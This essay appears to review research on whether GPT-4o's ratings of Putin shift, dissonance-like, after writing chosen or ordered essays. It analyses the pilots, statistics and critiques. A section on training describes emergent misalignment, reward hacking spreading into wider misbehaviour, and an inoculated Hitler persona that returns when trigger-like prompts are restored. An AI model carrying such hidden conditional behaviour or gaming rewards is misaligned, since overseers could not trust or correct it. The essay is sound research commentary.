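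Someone defending the term could reply that a balanced view is still a view, and that both essays contradict it. Lehr and colleagues had another model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, read the Putin essays from their second study and estimate how good a leader each writer thought Putin was. It put the writers of the favourable essays at about 6.5 out of 7 and the writers of the unfavourable ones at about 1.1, both more than two points from GPT-4o's own rating. But an answer of 4 could come from a historian who firmly held that a leader's record was mixed and would disagree with both essays, or from a person who had never thought about the matter and would disagree with neither.

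Some of the pilots come closer to having the model write an essay it disagrees with, because their control averages leaned one way. The figures below are from conversations in which the researchers ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay, with 50 conversations per group for Putin and 20 per group for the Chinese leader Xi Jinping.

| Question | After a control essay | After a favourable essay | After an unfavourable essay |
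|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, leadership style | 2.94 | 5.16 | 2.02 |
| Putin, overall leadership | 3.98 | 5.24 | 2.88 |
| Xi, overall leadership | 5.13 | 5.45 | 3.28 |
| Putin, vision | 5.84 | 5.90 | 5.34 |

When the model already leaned one way, writing an essay against that leaning moved its ratings more than writing one supporting it. Praise raised the low rating of Putin's leadership style by 2.2 points, while criticism lowered it by 0.9. Xi's rating started high, and criticism lowered it by 1.9 points, while praise raised it by 0.3.

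Dissonance theory would lead one to expect this pattern, since a more contrary essay should produce more conflict. But simple averaging predicts it too. Suppose the rating after an essay is a blend of the usual rating b and the essay's position E, with a weight w on the essay. The shift is then

w × (E − b),

which grows with the distance between the two. With E at 6.5 and w at one half, a favourable essay should raise the four ratings in the table by 1.8, 1.3, 0.7 and 0.3 points. The actual rises were 2.2, 1.3, 0.3 and 0.1.

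The formula fits only roughly. For the vision rating after unfavourable essays, it predicts a fall of 2.4 points, but the actual fall was 0.5. An essay can call Putin a bad leader without calling him short-sighted. Still, a larger shift after a more contrary essay is not distinctive evidence of dissonance. Geng and colleagues found that conservative reading material produced bigger shifts than progressive material, and they offer a similar explanation, that the models' initial answers leaned progressive and so had more room to move the other way.

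### Mild and strong disagreement

Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977), in *Dissonance and self-perception*, proposed that dissonance and self-perception are complementary theories, and that which one applies depends on how far the position a person argues for is from their own. They called the positions a person finds acceptable the latitude of acceptance, and those the person finds unacceptable the latitude of rejection. A student who thinks fees should stay as they are might accept a rise of 1% and reject one of 20%. On this account, self-perception explains any change of attitude after the student argues for the 1% rise, and dissonance explains any change after the student argues for the 20% rise.

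Only dissonance theory explains attitude change by discomfort, so their experiment gave some people something external to blame for any tension they felt. If tension drives the attitude change, this should prevent it, because people no longer connect the tension with what they wrote or said. If people infer their attitude from their behaviour, a false explanation for the tension should make no difference. Compared with a low-choice group, people with something else to blame did not change their attitudes after endorsing a position they found unacceptable, but did after endorsing an acceptable one.

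Ronis and Greenwald soon challenged this division between the two theories. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper replied in *On the relationship of data to theory* (1979) that neither theory alone could explain the existing results. A newer problem is that the 1977 experiment measured attitude change against a low-choice group, so it relied on a choice effect that Vaidis and colleagues did not find in their much larger study.

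Latitudes are useful even if the division between the theories turns out to be wrong, because they distinguish the historian with a firmly mixed view from the person with no view. Researchers could ask a model, in fresh conversations, whether it accepts or rejects each position from "very bad" to "very good". Both Putin essays would count as strongly discrepant if GPT-4o rejected both "very good" and "very bad", but neither would if it found most positions acceptable. Lehr and colleagues asked only for a rating, and a rating of 4 is compatible with either pattern of answers.

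### Finding a position to contradict

A proper test of counter-attitudinal writing needs a measured baseline, a position that the model expresses consistently and well to one side of the scale, and an essay that contradicts that position. Qi and Lerman (2026) met most of these requirements in *Confident but Conflicted*, though for a different purpose. They asked four models, including GPT-4o, how far they agreed with 12 health claims on a seven-point scale, repeating each question ten times and taking the most common answer as the baseline. Each model then generated a statement contradicting its own stance, and the researchers showed it that statement with a source attached. The sources ranged from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and the supporting evidence ranged from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial.

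They measured the response with what they call trust elasticity:

TE = d × (s₁ − s₀) / (a × e)

Here s₀ and s₁ are the stances before and after, and d is +1 or −1, chosen so that movement towards the counter-claim is positive. The values a and e are the grades given to the source and the evidence, each from 1 to 4. A model that moves two points towards the counter-claim in response to a level 2 source with level 2 evidence scores 2 / 4 = 0.5.

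All four models barely moved on clearly false claims, with averages between 0.02 and 0.26. They moved more on claims that overstate something real or state a reasonable point in absolute terms. GPT-4o's averages were 0.11 for false claims, 0.22 for overstated ones and 0.25 for absolute ones.

The model reads a challenge in this design and does not write an essay, so the results concern persuasion and not induced compliance, but they do suggest that choosing topics for an essay experiment is difficult. If nothing in the context window changes a model's answer, writing an essay may produce no shift to study, while an answer that changes easily may not have been much of a position. Models will also often decline to write against the positions they express most firmly.

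The best topics are probably in between. These would be moral or political questions on which a model averages around 2 out of 7 across several wordings and rejects the opposite position when asked directly. Researchers could then request essays for and against the model's position, and a neutral essay. A large shift towards the position argued in the contrary essay would at least be movement against an attitude the model had already expressed. Comparing that shift with the one predicted by the averaging formula would show whether the formula explained all of it.

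### When the conversation ends

A person who comes to support higher tuition fees during an experiment keeps that opinion afterwards. Sending messages to a chatbot does not change its weights, the numbers that the developer sets in training and that all users of the model share. Its answers should therefore return to their usual distribution in a new conversation. Lehr and colleagues' matched sets would have made little sense if each essay had affected the next conversation on the same account.

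Memory features are one exception. Lehr and colleagues left ChatGPT's memory on in their early pilots. In the third pilot, ChatGPT saved a memory in every control conversation with the free-choice wording and in none with the ordered wording, and the average ratings in those two groups differed by 0.4 points. The researchers had deleted each memory after the chat, so they suspected that saving one had somehow affected the answers.

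A model's stated beliefs can shift considerably within one long conversation. Geng and colleagues asked models a question, had them do a task that filled the context window, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety requests, GPT-5's stated beliefs had changed in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 24.9%. Reading up to 80,000 words by or about a political figure changed Grok 4's answers to political questions in 27.2% of cases and GPT-5's in 13.5%. When the models did their own web research instead, their answers changed in 1.7% to 10.8% of cases.

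The smaller percentages are hard to interpret, because some answers would change anyway if the model were asked again. If a model picks one of two sides with probability p, two independent answers disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). A model that picks the same side nine times in ten would therefore give two different answers 18% of the time. The large changes after debate are much harder to attribute to chance.

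Geng and colleagues also tested whether models' actions change along with their stated beliefs. They gave the models tools whose use implied a stance, as choosing a vegan restaurant implies some support for veganism, and had another model judge which stance each choice reflected. After debate, GPT-5's actions changed in 40.6% of cases, less often than its stated beliefs. Claude's actions changed in 40.0% of cases and its stated beliefs in 24.9%. In longer persuasion sessions, stated beliefs changed early and then levelled off, while actions kept changing. Text in the context window can therefore alter what a model does as well as what it says, but the two would probably match more closely if one underlying disposition drove both.

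The researchers measured these shifts immediately and did not test how long they last. Later text in the same conversation may undo them. Lampinen and colleagues extended the chakra conversation with an exchange in which the model seems to criticise its earlier claims, and the internal margin moved partway back.

### Training a model on the text

The other way a shift could outlast a conversation is if the developer trained the model on the text. Lehr and colleagues also switched off the ChatGPT setting called "improve the model for everyone". *Believe It or Not* (2025) compares several ways of implanting facts in a model, judging them by how widely the model applies the fact, how well the fact holds up when challenged, and what the model's internal representations look like. Training on synthetic documents did well on all three. Prompting produced shallower changes that tended to collapse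 under scrutiny. An essay in the context window is more like a prompt than like training, so its effect is probably shallow too, although the study covered isolated facts rather than opinions about politicians.

Training on a narrow set of examples can also have broad effects, and a technique called inoculation prompting limits them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters, and both habits carried over to unrelated requests. They then repeated the training with the line "You always speak in Spanish" added before each example, and removed the line for testing. This largely stopped the model from using Spanish on unrelated requests, but it still often used capitals.

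The technique also works on more serious habits. Training a model to write insecure code can lead it to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. When Tan and colleagues added a line telling the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant, those answers became much rarer, and the model still learned to write the insecure code.

Their explanation is that the added line makes the training examples less surprising. Training changes a model's weights to make the example text more probable, so if the prompt already makes Spanish probable, there is less to change. In one test, they first taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and the line "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar line about Alice, who wrote in capitals, worked less well.

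Inoculation prompting resembles external justification in people. In Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment, students who were paid twenty dollars to lie could explain the lie by the money, and their opinion of the tasks hardly changed. In inoculation prompting, an instruction explains why the model writes in Spanish, and the model's language elsewhere hardly changes. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* uses the party game Mafia as a comparison: a friend's lies during the game reveal nothing about their ethics, because the game calls for lying. Similarly, a line in the training prompt that invited the model to cheat on its tasks stopped the cheating from spreading into wider misbehaviour. The Mafia comparison is closer to Bem's theory than to Festinger's, since it concerns what an onlooker can infer from an act and involves no discomfort.

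The analogy has limits. Twenty dollars could justify almost any lie, but an inoculation prompt has to describe the behaviour. When Tan and colleagues used a similar prompt that didn't mention flawed code, it gave no protection. The behaviour also doesn't need to conflict with anything, since a model has no prior objection to Spanish. The human finding has also been less secure since the large replication.

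Researchers also disagree about why the technique works. *Inoculation prompting*, a blog post, announced the work by Tan and colleagues and a parallel paper by Wichers and colleagues. In the discussion below the post, a researcher on the parallel project described moving away from the original theory, which was that the prompt turned bad behaviour into obedience (the closest equivalent to a justification). The researcher now thinks that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training examples do, so training creates no pressure to strengthen the bad behaviour. Anthropic's account of the parallel project adds that longer training sometimes weakened the protection.

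Inoculated behaviour can also return in response to certain prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models whose training data led them to identify as Hitler. The inoculation prompt told them to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might have. With no prompt at test time, none of them identified as Hitler, but 90% did when the inoculation prompt was restored, and close paraphrases had a similar effect. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, found that similar wording only partly predicts which prompts bring a behaviour back. Prompts were more likely to do so when they produced internal activations like those in training.

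These experiments concern habits and harmful behaviour, but researchers could adapt the method to attitudes. They could train two copies of an open model on the same essays, which argue against a position the model expresses firmly. Only one copy's training prompts would include an instruction to write the essays. Both copies would then answer questions about the position in new conversations, without the essays in context. If inoculation works for opinions as it does for responding in Spanish, the copy trained with the instruction should stay closer to the model's original ratings.

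## Offering a model a nominal choice of essay

Study 2 of Lehr and colleagues also varies whether the model is instructed to write the essay, comparing a flat order with the nominal choice used throughout Study 1. In Study 2, the essay is in the context window rather than the training data.

The comparison matters because Study 1's result has a simple explanation. An essay praising Putin in the context window may make further praise more likely. Lehr and colleagues call this a context window effect and argue that it should be equally large whether the model was given a choice or an order. Lehr initially expected to find only this effect. Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds*, quotes Lehr as saying that the team almost left choice out of its early pilots because it seemed too far-fetched.

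### The two prompts

Study 2 had six groups of 150 conversations. GPT-4o wrote a pro-Putin essay, an anti-Putin essay or a control essay on the bell curve, and was either offered a choice or ordered to write it. Three researchers ran the 900 conversations on the ChatGPT website between 22 October and 1 November 2024, using four accounts. They again worked in matched sets, this time of six, and the procedure after the essay was the same as in Study 1.

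Both pro-Putin prompts open with the same description of a future study as in Study 1. After that they differ:

| | Nominal choice | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | "You can freely choose which type of essay to write" | "you must write a pro-Putin essay" |
| Reason | The researchers already have a few anti-Putin essays and "need more pro-Putin essays" | None |
| Request | "the case for Putin being either a good or a bad leader" | "the case for Putin being a good leader" |
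| Last line | None | "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin" |

The anti-Putin prompts swap the two sides. In the control group, the prompts either let GPT-4o "freely choose" what type of essay to write about the normal distribution or required it to write one because the researchers insisted.

GPT-4o seems never to have chosen to write the other essay. Claude 3.5 estimated what the writers of the freely chosen pro-Putin essays thought of Putin's leadership, and its estimates averaged 6.55 out of 7 with a standard deviation of 0.28. One anti-Putin essay among the 150 would have raised the standard deviation above 0.4. The same reasoning applies to the anti-Putin group. The researchers discarded refusals, so this finding covers only the conversations they kept.

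### Calculating the choice effect

As in Study 1, the main result uses a combined score for the four questions, measured in standard deviations across all the conversations. The averages were these:

| | Nominal choice | Order |
|---|---|---|
| After a pro-Putin essay | 1.241 | 0.846 |
| After a control essay | 0.005 | −0.100 |
| After an anti-Putin essay | −1.081 | −0.913 |
| Gap between pro and anti | 2.322 | 1.759 |

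An interaction is a difference between two differences. Here it is the pro–anti gap with a choice minus the pro–anti gap with an order:

[1.241 − (−1.081)] − [0.846 − (−0.913)] = 2.322 − 1.759 = 0.563

The standard error is 0.090, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.74.

Comparing only the two pro-Putin groups would not be enough, because the words "freely choose" might make GPT-4o rate everyone slightly more favourably. Its ratings of Putin would then rise after both pro- and anti-Putin essays, and the rise in the pro-Putin comparison would look like a choice effect. A uniform rise does not affect the interaction, because it leaves the gap between the pro- and anti-Putin groups unchanged.

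Lehr and colleagues' argument depends on this one number. They concede that ordinary text prediction could explain the shift in Study 1, but say that it would produce an interaction of zero. They infer from the interaction that the model has something like human consistency, and even something like a human self.

About three quarters of the gap (1.759 out of 2.322) was already present when GPT-4o was told which essay to write. Lehr and colleagues accept that this part may be a context window effect. They add that so much change without a choice is atypical of people, although the students studied by Vaidis and colleagues changed their attitudes just as much when told what to write.

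Lehr and colleagues write in their abstract that the change "increased sharply" with choice, and the Harvard Gazette describes "much larger effects". The gap grew by 32%. On the original seven-point scales, it averaged 1.04 points when the model was ordered to write the essay and 1.39 when it was given a choice, so choice added about a third of a point.

### Both sides and all four questions

Choice appears to strengthen the effects of praise and criticism about equally, but only after an adjustment. Ratings after pro-Putin essays were 0.395 higher when the model was offered a choice of essay than when it was told which to write (p < .0001). Ratings after anti-Putin essays were only 0.168 lower with a choice (p = .03), and that difference is not significant when only numeric answers are counted (p = .07).

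However, the control ratings were also 0.105 higher with a choice. Relative to the control group in the same choice condition, ratings rose 0.290 more after praise and fell 0.273 more after criticism with a choice than without one. Both differences are clearly significant. This comparison assumes that whatever raised the control ratings raised the others by the same amount. The control difference is uncertain (p = .08), so the even split of the effect between praise and criticism is less secure than the overall interaction, which does not depend on the control groups.

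Lehr and colleagues suggest that the essays may partly explain the general rise, since Claude rated the freely chosen ones, both for and against Putin, as slightly more favourable to him. That can't explain a rise in the control group, whose essays were about the bell curve.

The choice effect also differs between questions. Choice added about half a point to the pro–anti gap for overall leadership and for Putin's effect on Russia, 0.3 points for economic policy, and only 0.06 points for vision. This is probably because some ratings were already near the ends of the range GPT-4o used, as it seldom rated Putin much above 5 or below 2. After ordered criticism, its rating of his effect on Russia was already down to 2.28, and choice didn't lower it further. After ordered praise, its rating of his economic policies was already 5.13, and choice barely raised it. The leadership rating was further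 from both ends, and choice moved it in both directions. This explanation doesn't fit the vision rating, which could have fallen further but stayed at about 4.5 after criticism with or without a choice.

### What else differs between the prompts

According to the supplement, the prompts were otherwise held constant, but the table of quotations shows that this is only roughly true. The ordered prompt is more forceful, names the requested side more often, gives no reason, and rules out the other side in its final request. Cummins and colleagues object that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can change a model's answers in extreme and unintuitive ways. If so, any of these differences could contribute to the 0.563.

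The phrase "I insist" is the most obvious possible cause. It may make GPT-4o more guarded, either because the model was trained to be careful with users who press for propaganda, or because it imitates people, who often distance themselves from what they write under pressure. A guarded model might give ratings closer to its usual ones. Some indirect evidence fits this. When Claude estimated the writers' views, the scores for the ordered pro-Putin essays had a standard deviation of 0.76, compared with 0.28 for the freely chosen ones. About three scores near the bottom of the scale would produce that spread, and they could come from essays in which GPT-4o made its reluctance obvious. The transcripts are public, so someone could check whether such essays exist.

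The control groups partly test the effect of tone, because their prompts also contrast "I insist" with "freely choose". Their ratings of Putin differed by only 0.105 between the two wordings, so a forceful tone on its own has little effect on the ratings. But the control groups don't test the more relevant possibility that a forceful tone weakens the effect of an essay about Putin.

After the shared opening, the prompt ordering a pro-Putin essay contains three requests for praise, each worded differently. The choice prompt contains only one and also mentions anti-Putin essays. If favourable words simply led to favourable ratings, the ordered essay should have produced the larger shift, but it produced the smaller one. The repetition therefore probably worked against the result Lehr and colleagues reported, which counts in their favour.

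The mention of essays already gathered is harder to judge. It gives GPT-4o a practical reason for the request and suggests that the researchers want a balanced collection, whereas a demand for praise without a reason could suggest that the user admires Putin. In the tuition-fee experiment, both the high-choice and the low-choice students read that the committee needed more essays in favour, but in Study 2 only the choice prompts include such an explanation.

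When the final request lets the model argue either side, an essay praising Putin is some evidence about the character the model is playing, so a text predictor could reasonably continue with higher ratings of him. The essay is much weaker evidence if the user demanded praise. The resulting difference in ratings would be a real effect of choice, similar to Bem's account of how people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour.

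### Prompts that would isolate choice

A cleaner experiment would use two prompts that differ in only one sentence. Both could say that the researchers have enough anti-Putin essays and need pro-Putin ones, and end with the same request. One would add that the model is free to write either type, and the other that the researchers have assigned it the pro-Putin type.

Tone could be varied separately, which gives four versions:

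| | Polite | Forceful |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | "You are welcome to write either type." | "I insist that you decide for yourself which type to write." |
| Order | "Please write the pro-Putin type." | "I insist that you write the pro-Putin type." |

If having a choice causes the effect, the difference in ratings should be about as large between the two forceful versions as between the two polite ones. If the phrase "I insist" causes it, the two polite versions should produce nearly the same ratings.

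Another useful version would tell the model to write a pro-Putin essay but let it freely choose the title. The prompt would still offer a free choice, but not of which side to argue. A shift as large as the one in the original choice group would suggest that the phrase "freely choose" matters more than what the model is choosing.

Researchers would also need many paraphrases of each prompt, because the 900 conversations in Study 2 cover only one pair of pro-Putin prompts and one pair of anti-Putin prompts.

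In their last pilot, which used the API, Lehr and colleagues tried one alternative to the usual order, telling GPT-4o that it had been randomly assigned to write the essay. The choice effect was 0.906 measured against the usual order and 0.517 against random assignment (p = .02). That there was still an effect with the milder prompt is good evidence that "I insist" is not the whole explanation, but the effect was about two fifths smaller. With around 20 conversations per group, the drop could be partly chance (p is about .06 for the difference between the two no-choice versions). Lehr and colleagues' explanation is that a command makes the lack of choice more obvious.

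In the same pilot, GPT-4o probably refused the command to write a pro-Putin essay three times. The reported statistics imply that only 17 pro-Putin conversations with the command were usable, compared with 20 with random assignment and 20 with a choice.

### Whether freely chosen essays were better essays

GPT-4o might also have written more persuasive essays when invited than when ordered, and its ratings might simply have followed the stronger essays. To test this, Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 Putin essays from Study 2 on four seven-point scales. They had planned to ask how persuasive each essay was, but in a trial run Claude refused to call pro-Putin essays persuasive and seemed to give lower marks to those more favourable to Putin. They instead asked how satisfying the argument would be to someone who already shared the writer's view.

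| Claude's average rating | Pro, choice | Pro, order | Anti, choice | Anti, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer's opinion of Putin's leadership | 6.55 | 6.42 | 1.19 | 1.05 |
| Portrayal of Putin | 6.41 | 6.28 | 1.14 | 1.04 |
| Clarity | 6.92 | 6.87 | 6.93 | 6.97 |
| Satisfying to someone who agrees | 5.71 | 5.74 | 6.17 | 6.26 |

The differences are small. The freely chosen pro-Putin essays were slightly more favourable and slightly clearer, so stronger essays could explain some of the choice effect on that side. The freely chosen anti-Putin essays were milder and slightly less clear, yet GPT-4o rated Putin lower after writing them. A difference in essay strength would have produced the opposite result.

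Lehr and colleagues then added Claude's four ratings to their statistical model, which in effect compares the choice and order conditions among essays with equal scores. The interaction fell by only 6%, from 0.563 to 0.528, so essay quality, as Claude measured it, explains almost none of the choice effect.

Four ratings leave out much of what is in a 600-word essay, though. Nearly every essay scored close to 7 for clarity, so that scale hardly distinguished between them. Nobody scored which subjects the essays covered. If the freely chosen anti-Putin essays said more about the economy, that could explain why choice lowered the economic rating and not the rating of his effect on Russia (although the lack of room on the Russia scale also explains it). GPT-4o may also have added more disclaimers to its ordered essays, or mentioned more often that it was writing on request.

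A stricter check would swap the essays between the two conditions. Through the API, a researcher can place an essay written under the no-choice prompt after the prompt that offers a choice, or the reverse, and then ask for ratings. If the ratings depended on the prompt and not on which essay followed it, differences between the essays, including unmeasured ones, could not explain the result. The prompts' tone and the other differences between them described above could still affect the ratings, because the prompt stays in the context window with the essay.

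### The twelve pilots

Lehr and colleagues ran twelve pilots before registering Study 2 and report all of them in their supplement, including those that didn't support the choice effect. In the table below, the choice effect is how much larger the gap between the pro-essay and anti-essay conditions was when the model had a nominal choice, calculated from the published averages. The first nine rows are in points on a seven-point scale. The last three use combined scores in standard deviations, so they can't be compared directly with the others.

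| Pilot | What GPT-4o rated | Conversations per essay group | Gap after an order | Choice effect (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Putin, overall leadership | 50 | 2.36 | 0.68 (0.13) |
| 2 | Putin, vision | 50 | 0.56 | 0.52 (0.17) |
| 3 | Putin, leadership style | 50 | 3.14 | 0.12 (0.09) |
| 4 | Xi, overall leadership | 20 | 2.18 | 0.18 (0.19) |
| 5 | Xi, overall leadership, with extra question | 20 | 1.03 | 0.93 (0.20) |
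| 6 | Sisi, overall leadership, with extra question | 15 | 2.00 | 0.67 (0.21) |
| 7 | Putin, effect on Russia, with extra question | 15 | 2.40 | 0.50 (0.16) |
| 8 | Putin, leadership style, with extra question | 15 | 2.90 | 0.13 (0.18) |
| 9 | Putin, economic policies, with extra question | 15 | 1.03 | 0.63 (0.26) |
| 10 | Putin, four questions combined | 20 | 1.75 | 0.26 (0.14) |
| 11 | The same, told to disregard the essay | 20 | 1.50 | 0.87 (0.27) |
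| 12 | The same as 11, through the API | about 20 | 1.25 | 0.91 (0.21) |

The effect is positive in all twelve, and in eight it is more than twice its standard error. If the wording made no difference, the chance of all twelve being positive would be 1 in 4,096. GPT-4o did respond differently to the two kinds of prompt, but the size and cause of the difference are uncertain.

In the first pilot, choice made a difference only for anti-Putin essays. The leadership rating fell to 2.88 after critical essays written under orders and to 2.10 after those written by choice, while the corresponding ratings after favourable essays were 5.24 and 5.14. The second pilot also found a clear effect only for the anti side. The third, on leadership style, was inconclusive, partly because of the trouble with ChatGPT's memory feature in the control groups. Lehr and colleagues reused the first pilot's wording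 in the fourth, replacing Putin with Xi Jinping. They expected an effect large enough to detect with 20 conversations per group, but didn't find one. They began to worry that the first two results had been flukes, or that a model update had weakened the effect.

Lehr and colleagues responded by strengthening the manipulation. In pilots 5 to 9, after the essay, they asked GPT-4o whether it agreed that it had "just freely chose[n]" to write it, or, in the ordered groups, that it had not had a choice. The choice effect for Xi rose from 0.18 to 0.93. They report significant evidence in four of these five pilots, but their summary table lists one of the four, pilot 7, as only a trend. The descriptions differ because they ran several tests on each pilot, and those tests didn't always give the same result.

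The extra question seems to have increased the choice effect in an unexpected way, mainly by reducing the influence of ordered essays. Between the two Xi pilots, the pro–anti gap after a choice fell slightly, from 2.35 to 1.95 points, while the gap after an order fell by more than half, from 2.18 to 1.03. Perhaps a model more readily discounts an essay it has just acknowledged writing to order. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers also began encouraging answers between whole numbers in pilot 5.

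The Harvard Gazette says that replications with Xi and Sisi "confirmed" the result. They did confirm the basic shift towards the essay, but support for the choice effect comes only from replications that included the extra question, because the one pilot on another leader without it was inconclusive.

Pilot 12 tested the extra question more directly by running each conversation both with and without it. The question made little difference to the choice effect, which was 0.94 with it and 0.91 without. GPT-4o often replied that it had no choice, even in the group that was nominally given one. Lehr and colleagues admit that the model was partly right, since the prompt had steered it toward one side of the issue.

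Leadership style is the only question that twice failed to show a clear effect of choice, in pilots 3 and 8, and Lehr and colleagues say they don't know why. A plausible explanation is again that the ratings had little room to move further. When GPT-4o was ordered to write the essay, its rating was already about 5.1 after praise and between 2.0 and 2.2 after criticism, close to the highest and lowest ratings it usually gave Putin. In pilot 3, it gave a rating of exactly 2 after all 50 freely chosen anti-Putin essays.

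### The instruction to disregard the essay

Pilots 10 and 11 led to the final procedure. In pilot 10, choice widened the pro–anti gap by 15%, which was not quite significant (p = .07). In pilot 11, Lehr and colleagues added an instruction to ignore the essay and give "true perceptions", and choice widened the gap by 58%.

They had expected this because they suspected that demand characteristics were stronger after an order than after a choice. That would make the ordered essays look more influential than they were and hide part of the choice effect, which the new instruction would then reveal.

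Another possible explanation for these numbers is that GPT-4o follows the instruction to set aside the earlier task more fully when that task was plainly somebody else's demand. The choice effect would then partly measure how well GPT-4o follows an instruction to disregard something. The two pilots had only 20 conversations per group, so they can't separate these explanations, and the increase from 15% to 58% may be partly due to chance. Study 2 used the instruction in every conversation. Repeating it without the instruction in half of the conversations would show how much the choice effect depends on the instruction.

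### What the registration adds

Lehr and colleagues registered Study 2 on 21 October 2024 and began collecting data the next day. This protected the results better than in Study 1, because they could not stop when the results looked good or drop an inconvenient group. The interaction is also more than six times its standard error, and it hardly depends on the scoring rule they had to invent afterwards. It is 0.536 using GPT-4o's numbers and 0.583 using its words. Chance and flexible analysis are very unlikely to explain it.

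The researchers tried several versions of the procedure in pilots and registered one that gave a clear choice effect. They write that the effect needs "some experimental finesse to elicit". Developing a procedure this way is normal and sensible, but it tends to select conditions in which the effect is unusually strong, or looked strong by luck, and registration can't correct for that. The results fit that pattern, since choice widened the gap by 58% in pilot 11 and by 32% in the registered study that copied it.

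The selection of questions had a similar effect. Study 2 used the four questions on which earlier pilots had found a choice effect for Putin, and left out leadership style, on which they hadn't. If a fifth question on leadership style had shown the same 0.12-point effect as in pilot 3, the average choice effect would have been only slightly smaller, at 0.30 points instead of 0.35.

According to the main article, the team predicted "prior to knowing the result" that choice would make no difference. They held that view until the first pilot, which had 50 conversations per group and less closely matched prompts than Study 2, unexpectedly showed an effect. By the time they registered Study 2, the pilots had left them "relatively certain" that they would find an effect, so Study 2 confirmed what they already expected.

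No one outside the team appears to have replicated the comparison between choice and order. The three replications by Cummins and colleagues followed Study 1, which has no ordered essays. Running the original prompts alongside a polite order on a current model would take little effort, and would test whether the effect persists and how much of it depends on the words "I insist".

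## Whether it matters who wrote the essay

Lehr and colleagues' interpretation of the choice effect assumes that GPT-4o's ratings depend on whether the model wrote the essay itself. Dissonance theory and self-perception theory both concern a person's own act. A student who reads another person's case for higher tuition fees may find it convincing, but neither theory predicts any attitude change beyond that persuasion.

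Janis and King found that people changed their attitudes more after improvising a speech than after hearing one. If GPT-4o is like people in this way, an essay should shift its ratings more when it wrote the essay than when it only read it. If only the words matter, the shift should be the same in both cases.

### Essays supplied by the user

In their three repetitions of Study 1, Cummins and colleagues varied whether GPT-4o wrote the essay or received it in the user's message. They ran the first repetition on the chat website and the second through the API. In the third, they put the whole exchange into a single block of text, with labels attributing each part to the model or the user.

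In every condition of all three repetitions, GPT-4o rated Putin higher after a favourable essay than after a critical one, even when the user had supplied the whole essay. An essay can therefore shift the model's ratings even if the model didn't write it, so Study 1 alone is not evidence that GPT-4o was changing its views to match its own behaviour.

Cummins and colleagues go further and say that the shift occurred "independent of its author". They show the average for each condition in a bar chart, but report no test of whether the shift was equally large for both kinds of essay. The number that would answer this is

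(pro − anti, model wrote it) − (pro − anti, user supplied it).

Both conditions can show an effect even if it is much larger in one of them. In Study 1, the pro–anti gap was 2.07 standard deviations, with a t of 18.9. If user-supplied essays produced half that gap, with the same spread and number of conversations, their t would still be about 9.4. Both effects would be clear, even though the effect was twice as large when the model wrote the essay. Cummins and colleagues have posted their data, so other researchers can calculate the difference and its confidence interval.

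A model's attitude could shift equally after reading a supplied essay and after writing its own, but for different reasons. An essay in the user's message may suggest that the user agrees with it, so the model might move towards that essay's position partly to agree with the user, and towards its own essay's position for some other reason.

### The argument in the letter

Cummins and colleagues' argument against treating the choice effect as a sign of selfhood has six steps:

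1. Any effect that a prompt has on a model can be explained mechanically as an effect of the text in its context window.
2. The context window is therefore a fact about how the model works and not a rival hypothesis to selfhood. An appeal to selfhood tries to explain, at another level, why this particular text had this particular effect.
3. Models also respond strongly to arbitrary changes in the format or wording of a prompt, and explaining those responses doesn't require anything like a self.
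4. Lehr and colleagues give no evidence that the response to the choice wording is any different.
5. They also say that GPT-4o was persuaded by the act of choosing to write the essay, which requires the model to distinguish meaningfully between its own text and the user's.
6. The model makes no such distinction, because all text enters the context window whoever wrote it, and supplied essays shift the ratings too.

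The point about the context window is correct, but it doesn't favour either side. If every effect on a model is a context window effect, calling it one doesn't show that it isn't cognitive, just as tracing a decision to neurons doesn't show that nobody made it. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff similarly object to dismissing models as "just next-token predictors" without specifying which critical capacity they lack. Cummins and colleagues are less open to this objection because they name one, the ability to tell one's own text from someone else's.

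The two teams also use "context window effect" differently. Lehr and colleagues mean only the carry-over of favourable or unfavourable content, which doesn't explain the choice effect in Study 2. Cummins and colleagues mean any influence of the text in the window, including any other effect the choice prompt's wording might have. Rejecting the narrower explanation therefore doesn't leave selfhood as the only alternative.

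The letter's experiments bear only on the last two steps. An essay that GPT-4o did not write can shift its ratings, but none of the experiments varied choice, so they don't test whether a nominal choice would increase the shift. The two sides are not far apart on the basic shift, since Lehr told the Harvard Gazette that it "does make sense" for positive text about Putin to lead to more of it.

The last step also goes beyond its evidence, because two sources of text can both influence a model but in different ways. A person's opinion may change after reading a newspaper and after writing a letter to it, and the person can still tell what they read from what they wrote.

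### The reply

In the abstract of their reply, Lehr and colleagues reject the charge of anthropomorphism. They say their article clearly stated that GPT-4o mimics humanlike dissonance and that the results do not indicate sentience. They also say they have new data that "invalidate" the letter's "evidentiary claim".

The first answer doesn't fully meet the criticism, because Cummins and colleagues dispute the claim that GPT-4o has an analogue of human selfhood, which Lehr and colleagues made without claiming sentience. To overturn the letter's evidence, the new data would presumably have to show that authorship matters, for example that the shift or the choice effect is smaller when someone else wrote the essay.

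### What can mark a text as the model's own

Chat software starts each message in the model's context window with a marker that shows whether the developer, the user or the model is speaking. Developers then train the model mainly on messages from the model's side of the conversation. The model could therefore learn to treat the two sides differently.

These markers show whose turn the text is in, not necessarily who wrote it. Through an API, a researcher can often put any text into the model's turn and continue the conversation as if the model had written it. Researchers call such text a prefill.

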